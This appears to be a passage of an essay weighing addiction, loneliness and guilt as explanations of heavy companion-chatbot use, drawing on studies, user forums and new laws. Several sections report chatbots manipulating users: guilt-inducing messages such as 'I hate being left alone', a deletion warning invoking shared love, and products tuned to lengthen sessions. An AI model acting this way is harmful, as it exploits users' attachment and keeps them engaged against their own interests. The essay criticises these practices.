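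The brain evidence is weaker than the title suggests. Across the whole midbrain region, responses to social pictures did not differ significantly between isolation and fasting. They were not significantly stronger after isolation than on the ordinary day in either analysis. Instead, people responded less to food after isolation, as if being deprived of company had narrowed their interests.

Tomova and colleagues also trained a computer program to distinguish brain responses to food from responses to flowers after fasting. The program could also distinguish responses to social pictures from responses to flowers after isolation, but it was right only 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It was right almost as often on the ordinary day, at 53%. The participants' own reports are therefore better evidence than the scans that isolation causes craving.

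A second experiment found similarities between loneliness and hunger. In *Homeostatic Regulation of Energetic Arousal During Acute Social Isolation*, Stijovic, Forbes and colleagues (2023) had 30 women spend eight hours in a laboratory on each of three days. The women had no social contact on one day, no food on another, and both meals and calls with friends or family on the third. Isolation lowered their energy by 1.7 points on a 16-point range, and hunger by 1.3. During a Covid-19 lockdown, days without company also lowered energy in people who lived alone or were especially sociable.

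Experiments on mice show how this regulation might work. In *Dorsal Raphe Dopamine Neurons Represent the Experience of Social Isolation*, isolation altered the connections to a small group of dopamine cells. These cells then reacted more strongly when the mouse first met another mouse, and activating them made mice seek company. A dopamine response to social contact can therefore reflect an unmet need in an animal that has never had a drug.

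Addiction differs from hunger in what causes the deficit. People get hungry whether or not they have ever tasted a particular dish, but they go through opioid withdrawal only after taking opioids. Loneliness that began before someone downloaded a companion app is more like hunger.

### Satisfying a need or only stirring it up

A chatbot might satisfy a lonely person's need for company, relieve it briefly, or keep it active without satisfying it. Each of these effects would lead to a different pattern of use.

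| What to observe | Satisfies the need | Relieves it briefly | Keeps it active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wish for company after a conversation | Stays low for as long as after seeing a friend | Drops, then soon returns to its old level | Stays the same or rises |
| How sessions end | The user has had enough | The user feels better for the moment | Something interrupts, such as sleep or work |
| Use over several weeks | Steady, or falling as the person feels better | Frequent but steady, unless life gets lonelier | Long sessions that may get longer |
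| Use after a day with friends | Falls | Falls | Falls until the app stirs up the wish again |

All of these patterns can occur without repeated use changing the user. If the allostatic model is right, the wish for company should return stronger than it was before the person started using chatbots, and keep growing as use continues. Frequent use is compatible with all of these accounts.

*Modulation of social valence by insular cortex activity during acute social isolation* reports that briefly isolated mice sought more contact afterwards, mostly early in the test. Their interest then declined, which may mean that the contact was satisfying a need. If chatbots satisfy people in the same way, people should have their longest conversations after a lonely day and end them without much reluctance.

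Existing trials best fit the view that chatbots relieve loneliness only briefly. Loneliness fell during a conversation, but weeks of daily use brought little or no lasting benefit. A chat with a stranger wouldn't relieve loneliness for long either, because the need for company returns, as hunger does. The important measure is how long the relief lasts compared with relief from human company.

There is some evidence that a chatbot can keep the need for company active. In one trial, people who used Replika briefly wanted company more than people who played word games did. Kirk and colleagues similarly describe the month-long British trial as producing a desire for social interaction without a matching sense of mutual understanding. They found that people who were sadder about losing the chatbot were more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, especially if they had used a relationship-seeking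 model. But people who enjoy a chatbot that meets their needs would also be sorry to lose it and want to use another.

Even contact with real people can leave the desire for company unsatisfied. In a study by Stijovic and colleagues, participants had four half-hour conversations with friends or family on the day they could eat and make calls. Their desire for company still rose by about 1.5 points an hour on a 100-point scale, compared with 3.7 points when they were isolated. Their desire for food didn't rise that day, because meals satisfied it. Two hours of calls may have been too little, or people may need to be in the same room.

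In *New Study Shows Similarities in Brain's Craving Responses to Social Isolation* (2020), a summary of Tomova and colleagues' work, the US National Center for Complementary and Integrative Health says a vital next question is how much contact, and what kinds, would meet people's social needs. Researchers could adapt Stijovic and colleagues' experiment to include chatbots. After eight hours alone, participants would spend half an hour talking to a friend, talking to a chatbot or staying alone. Until bedtime, the researchers would track how much participants wanted company. They could also record who accepted an invitation to a meal with other participants.

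People may stop wanting company without having had enough of it. In Tomova and colleagues' study, people who were lonelier to begin with craved company less after ten hours alone than other participants did, and their midbrains responded less to social pictures. Long-term loneliness may weaken the wish for company, much as someone who has missed several meals can lose their appetite. None of the participants was severely lonely, though, so the pattern might differ in people who are. A heavy chatbot user who has stopped missing their friends may have had enough company or may have given up on it.

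### A drug that seems to care

Talking to a companion chatbot is rewarding partly because of what the user believes about it. Many users see their companion as a particular individual who knows them and cares how their day went, whereas the effect of a cigarette doesn't depend on the smoker having any such belief about it.

A chatbot can create this impression even without remembering the user. In the month-long trial, people whose chatbot had no memory of earlier conversations still rated relationship-seeking models as 13 points more personalised than relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale. Kirk and colleagues suggest that a warm manner can create an illusion of personal attention. People were also fairly comfortable telling all of the chatbots about themselves. Those who discussed personal topics were more comfortable with this than those who debated policy, by 4 points in the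 first week and 9 points by the fourth.

This growing openness has no obvious equivalent in drug use. Someone who has told a chatbot about their childhood, debts and divorce would have to start again with a new one, as they would with a new friend or therapist. They may therefore stay with the old one even if they no longer enjoy it much, and even if their emotional baseline and sensitivity to cues have not changed.

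Users can also feel obligated to a companion or guilty about leaving it, as some of the Reddit users described earlier did. A chatbot's manipulative replies when users say goodbye can encourage these feelings.

People can return to a companion chatbot out of obligation, a motive that neither addiction model includes. Suppose a student who is in a good mood, has no urge to chat and has an exam in the morning opens the app anyway because her companion's last message was "I hate being left alone." She may want to use the app less and have no trouble doing so once she stops feeling responsible for the companion. To others, though, she could seem to have lost control, because she keeps using the app against her own interests.

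She does feel better after replying, so her guilt works through negative reinforcement. Unlike withdrawal, though, the guilt depends on what the chatbot writes and how she interprets it. It could appear after a single conversation, whereas withdrawal requires repeated use. A reassuring message could also make the guilt disappear, but it could not end withdrawal.

Telling users that the chatbot has no feelings may not be enough, since some already believe this and still feel guilty. Changing the chatbot's behaviour seems more promising. If the companion wished the student luck and told her to get some sleep, she would have much less reason to stay, though she might also grow fonder of it.

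### When dependence does harm

People depend on friends and spouses, and suffer when they lose them. If we judged a dependence by how much people suffer when it ends, marriage would look more dangerous than many drugs. Bales and Rogers cite a large Finnish study in which men's deaths from heart disease and stroke roughly doubled in the month after their partner died. They also cite research linking bereavement to death rates between 15% and more than 200% higher, depending on age. Some of this increase may come from habits or hardships the couple shared.

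A dependence is better judged by how it affects the person's life while it lasts. Good relationships help people cope with stress, and security at home can make it easier to take on challenges elsewhere. A night-shift nurse who talks to a chatbot on her breaks and meets friends on her days off may depend on it without harm. If she starts cancelling on her friends because the chatbot is easier company, the dependence has begun to harm her friendships, even if she talks to the chatbot no more than before.

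The comparison with hunger suggests a less visible kind of harm. Loneliness is unpleasant, but it pushes people to phone a friend or join a club. A chatbot that relieved it completely could weaken that push without providing everything that friends do, such as driving someone to hospital or noticing that they have stopped answering the door. The user might be happy with every conversation and have no symptoms of addiction, yet have nobody to ask for help in a crisis.

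How much this matters depends on what other company the person could find. For someone who is housebound and has outlived most of their friends, a few hours of relief from loneliness each day may be a clear benefit. But a lonely month without the chatbot might have led a shy 15-year-old at a new school to make friends they would keep for years. Two people can use the same chatbot for the same number of hours and feel equally attached to it, yet one may be helped and the other harmed.

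Some people would object that this treats chatbots too much like friends. Friends have their own interests. They get tired, go home, disagree, and sometimes need help, which limits how much one person can rely on them and gives that person practice at caring for someone else. Most friends also have no reason to maximise the time a person spends with them, while a company may measure that time and adjust its chatbot to increase it.

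This reply is strong because it identifies a conflict of interest that continues even when the user is content. It also changes how to understand the user's feeling of obligation. A friend benefits when someone stays up late to comfort them, but when the student stays up late to comfort a chatbot, the company gets a longer session and there is little reason to think that anyone else gains. If AI systems turned out to have interests, the user might owe them something, but the systems wouldn't necessarily benefit from every extra hour of conversation.

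But some human partners fail this test. They may be jealous, cut their partner off from friends or threaten to harm themselves if the partner leaves. We call these relationships unhealthy because of how one person treats the other, even if the bond is as strong as in a happy marriage. We can judge companion chatbots the same way. A chatbot that encourages its user to see friends, lets them leave without protest and isn't built to meet a target for hours of use avoids most of the objection, even though its user may become just as attached to it.

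## How users stop and why they return

When and why people return to a chatbot after deleting the app is another test of the addiction models. They can reinstall it within minutes, whereas people who lose a chatbot because a company shuts it down can't relapse.

In the allostatic model, distress should peak soon after quitting and then ease, and cutting down gradually should make it milder. Under incentive sensitisation, a cue such as a notification could prompt someone to return even after months of feeling well. If people use chatbots mainly because they lack company, they should return when they are lonely, however long ago they quit, and new relationships should help most.

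The simple calculation used earlier suggests that gradual cuts may have to be large. By the twentieth session, the user who recovers slowly takes 40.5 units, and the opposing reaction, B, has reached 30.5. B shrinks only if each session adds less to it than fades before the next one:

g·d < (1 − r)·B

With g = 0.1 and r = 0.95, B falls only if the dose is below about 15 units. If the user halves their dose to 20, they feel bad during every session and B still grows. At a steady 10 units, B falls, but only to 20, so they have to keep cutting. The numbers are invented, but they show that someone could go from six hours a day to three, feel no better after a month, and still have a lowered baseline.

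### Three types of heavy user

For *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, Shen, Huang and colleagues searched 14 Reddit forums for posts and comments about chatbot addiction. They analysed 334 in which people described their own experience, and identified three types of addiction. Escapist role-players become absorbed in fictional worlds, pseudosocial companion users treat a chatbot as a friend or partner, and people in an "epistemic rabbit hole" can't stop asking questions. The type was unclear in 110 entries.

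For each type of entry, the percentages below are out of the entries that mentioned any symptom. Only nine rabbit-hole entries did, so the table shows counts for that type.

| | Escapist role-play | Pseudosocial companion | Epistemic rabbit hole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries | 125 | 86 | 13 |
| Main attraction | Favourite characters, escape from problems | An intimate relationship | Information |
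| Most common background factor | Excessive daydreaming | Loneliness | Unclear |
| Preoccupation | 66% | 47% | 4 of 9 |
| Conflict with other activities | 34% | 33% | 6 of 9 |
| Trouble managing emotions | 17% | 36% | 2 of 9 |
| Relapse | 23% | 22% | 0 of 9 |
| Withdrawal | 17% | 22% | 1 of 9 |

Relapse was equally common in the two larger types, although the two groups wanted different things from a chatbot. A symptom checklist would therefore miss much of how they differ.

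Shen and colleagues found that some users spent more time with chatbots, but it was more common for users to open more conversations or use chatbots for more purposes. This isn't tolerance in the usual sense, though the researchers suggest that the broadening is a form of it. However, people who find a product useful for one thing often try it for another.

### Relapse after days and after months

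Some accounts of relapse fit the allostatic model well. One user in the same study felt stressed and had chest pain when doing anything other than chatting. Only chatting relieved the stress, and the user repeatedly deleted and reinstalled the app. A teenager in Namvarpour and colleagues' earlier study of Character.AI posts had deleted the app "countless times" and always reinstalled it when feeling low. But the low mood may have come before any chatbot use.

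Another user began chatting while stuck in an isolating job. The user later left the job but still couldn't stop, and reinstalled the app whenever the urge came back. The job doesn't seem to fully explain the continued use. Habit, stronger wanting or a lowered baseline could each have kept it going, but so could loneliness, which may have persisted after the user left the job.

Some users also relapse much later. 404 Media's *Inside ‘AI Addiction’ Support Groups* describes Nathan, who deleted Character.AI in late 2023 after wishing at a sleepover that he could leave the room to chat. About a year later he reinstalled it and used it for a few months. David, a 40-year-old web developer, could go a week or two without his habit before it returned "like a light switch gets flipped".

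Both stories sound like incentive sensitisation, but neither includes what happened just before the relapse. Nathan might have seen a cue, had a lonely week or wondered whether the app had improved. To tell these apart, researchers would have to ask people who have quit, every day for at least a year, about their mood, company and urges.

While trying to quit, two users in the study by Shen and colleagues dreamed about using a chatbot. One woke up believing they had relapsed. People who give up drugs also have such dreams, but a dream shows only that quitting was on the person's mind.

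### Messages that make leaving harder

When users tried to delete their Character.AI accounts in 2025, a message warned that they would lose their characters and chats, along with "the love that we shared" and "the memories we have together". Warning users about lost data is reasonable because deletion is permanent, but the mention of love gives them no information they need. One user called the message manipulative. Nobody has measured how many people the message stopped from deleting their accounts.

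This message could work on someone with no addiction, because it appeals to attachment and guilt. In Namvarpour and colleagues' later study, one user felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because doing so seemed to hurt the chatbot.

Consumer groups have complained to the US Federal Trade Commission about emails that promote characters to inactive users, according to 404 Media. One member of a recovery forum constantly received messages from characters and felt as if the app knew about the addiction. In incentive-sensitisation theory, a familiar character's name in an inbox is the kind of cue that could restart use.

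### What helped people quit

Shen and colleagues found 79 entries in which users rated a way of quitting or cutting down. The most common approach was to break the habit, often by deleting the app or account. It helped in 13 cases and failed in 15.

Escapist role-players had more success with substitutes. Of 19 entries about hobbies or alternative outlets, such as writing stories, gaming or role-playing with people, 18 described them as helpful. One person managed urges by taking part in fan communities for the characters they used to chat with. This is surprising if cues drive relapse, since these communities are full of reminders of the characters, but they may have satisfied the same interest as the chatbot.

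Seven users reported trying to make real connections, which helped all four companion-type users and none of the three role-players. This fits the idea that companion users lack company, but seven people is a very small sample. If user type made no difference, this split would occur by chance once in 35 times. The researchers compared several strategies across three types, so one striking pattern could easily be a coincidence.

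The posts by teenagers provide some support. In 18 of them, teenagers used Character.AI less once they had new friends, a relationship or other things to do. One stopped role-playing with a bot after getting a boyfriend because "I had the real thing." If a lowered baseline had been the main problem, a boyfriend might have helped, but the urge to chat should have taken time to fade. The posts are too brief to show whether it did. Some teenagers may instead have found friends because they had already cut down.

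In another 17 posts, users said they left because stricter filters had made the app boring. Under the allostatic model, people who get less from each conversation should chat more or look for a stronger substitute. Some teenagers tried similar apps, but others seem to have lost interest, as they might in a television series that got worse.

### Who joins a recovery group

Aspen Deguzman, who was 18 when interviewed by 404 Media, founded a Reddit forum for people quitting Character.AI. The forum had more than 800 members by mid-2025. Deguzman was trying to taper off and played other games to resist the urge to chat. A man named David started another forum after a therapist dismissed his concerns. Michigan Public (2026) describes a Discord group run by the Human Line Project. The group's members typically spent hours in conversations with chatbots that kept affirming them. The group's moderators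 stress that it doesn't replace therapy.

These groups offer support that a therapist unfamiliar with chatbots may not. *You Need to Drop the App* (Namvarpour, Mhetras and colleagues, 2026) examined replies to 144 posts by teenagers about relying too much on Character.AI. Most replies offered advice or emotional support, though some were mocking. Teenagers who wrote about withdrawal or excessive use tended to get practical advice, while those who had relapsed more often got reassurance. The study didn't test whether either kind of reply helped them stop.

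Someone who deletes an app, feels bored for two days and forgets about it has no reason to join a forum about quitting, and neither does someone who is happy with their companion. People who recover may stop posting, while those who keep relapsing stay. The forums also leave out people who are too ashamed to post or don't speak English, and probably many older people who rarely use Reddit. Members may learn to talk about being "clean" and relapsing, which makes their experience sound more like drug addiction.

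### Break reminders and time limits

Lawmakers have concentrated on long sessions. California's Senate Bill 243, which the governor signed in October 2025, requires companion chatbot companies to show a notice at least every three hours during continuing use to users they know are minors, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)*. The notice must remind the user to take a break and state that the chatbot isn't human. Companies don't have to show it to adults. An earlier version, described by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, would have reminded all users every three hours that they were talking to a machine. People harmed by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, according to the law firm ZwillGen.

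China's rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026 and cover adults too. After every two hours of continuous use, a service must remind the user to watch their time, according to City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a Japanese translation of the full text. If a user shows signs of excessive dependence or addiction, the service must also prominently remind them that AI generated the content. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) describes both reminders as applying only to users with such signs, but the full text has no such condition for the two-hour reminder.

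SiliconANGLE (2025) reported in December that the draft rules would require services to ask users to take a break after two hours. The final wording is weaker, but the final rules are stronger on leaving. A service must stop promptly when a user asks to exit and may not prolong the conversation to prevent it. Services may not offer minors virtual partners or relatives, and must provide a mode for minors with optional time limits.

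Companies have added similar features, such as ChatGPT's break reminders and Character.AI's temporary two-hour limit for teenagers. Each measure can work only if it affects whatever keeps the person chatting.

| Measure | What it would have to affect | Who might not benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Break reminder | Recovery time, or chatting on without thinking | People who dismiss it or have many short sessions |
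| Reminder that the chatbot isn't human | Attachment or guilt | People who know this and feel attached anyway |
| Daily time limit | Recovery time, sleep and time with others | People who switch apps or have no other company |
| Exit without pleading | Obligation and curiosity | People who don't want to leave |
| No emails from characters | Cues | People who return because they are lonely |

A person who chats for 15 minutes 20 times a day spends five hours with a chatbot and may never see a reminder, while someone who spends three hours on a story every Sunday would see one each week. Milton and colleagues suggest that how often people use chatbots, and how their use changes, may indicate dependence better than session length. Most of their participants were not companion users, but the same could be true of companions.

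Short breaks might increase wanting by splitting one long session into several intense ones, if people respond like the rats in the intermittent-access experiments. Under the allostatic model, a ten-minute break after two hours would do little harm but bring little recovery.

No published trial seems to have tested whether break reminders reduce chatbot use or distress. The closest evidence comes from *Safety Nudges* (2026), which tested real-time warnings about the risks of chatbots. Paid participants who used ChatGPT or Claude saw the warnings for about a week. The warnings weren't designed to prompt breaks, and the study didn't establish that anyone changed their behaviour.

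Companies could test reminders fairly easily by showing them to randomly chosen users. They would need to track total use over several weeks, because people might end a session early and start another an hour later. They would also need to ask about mood, sleep and loneliness, since someone who chats less could still feel worse.

### Choosing a treatment

A clinician can't decide how to help someone just by calling them addicted. If the person's baseline mood has fallen, they may need to cut down and get through some bad weeks. If cues set off their urges, blocking the app's emails and removing it from their phone could help, and they should be ready for urges even after they feel well. A lonely person needs company, and someone who stays out of guilt may only need a chatbot that doesn't pressure them to stay.

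Complete abstinence isn't always practical. David used the same chatbots for coding, erotic stories and something like therapy. Giving them up could make his job harder, but using them only for work would still expose him to cues for the other uses. Separate accounts or software that blocks role-play might suit him better, though nobody has tested either approach.

Abrupt removal is most dangerous for people who have no one else to turn to. One teenager in Namvarpour and colleagues' later study had used a companion app to manage their mental health, then lost access because of their age. Other users who supported protections for minors still wanted alternatives and time to adjust. China's rules require advance notice of a closure where possible, but they don't set a minimum notice period or require companies to help users find other support.

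Cutting down gradually gives an isolated person time to find other support, but if they find none, it only postpones the loneliness. A clinician or parent could start by asking what the person uses the chatbot for and who else could provide it, then reduce use as the new support becomes reliable. If the chatbot is encouraging self-harm or feeding delusions, waiting may be more dangerous than stopping at once. Someone should then stay in close contact with the person during the first days without it.
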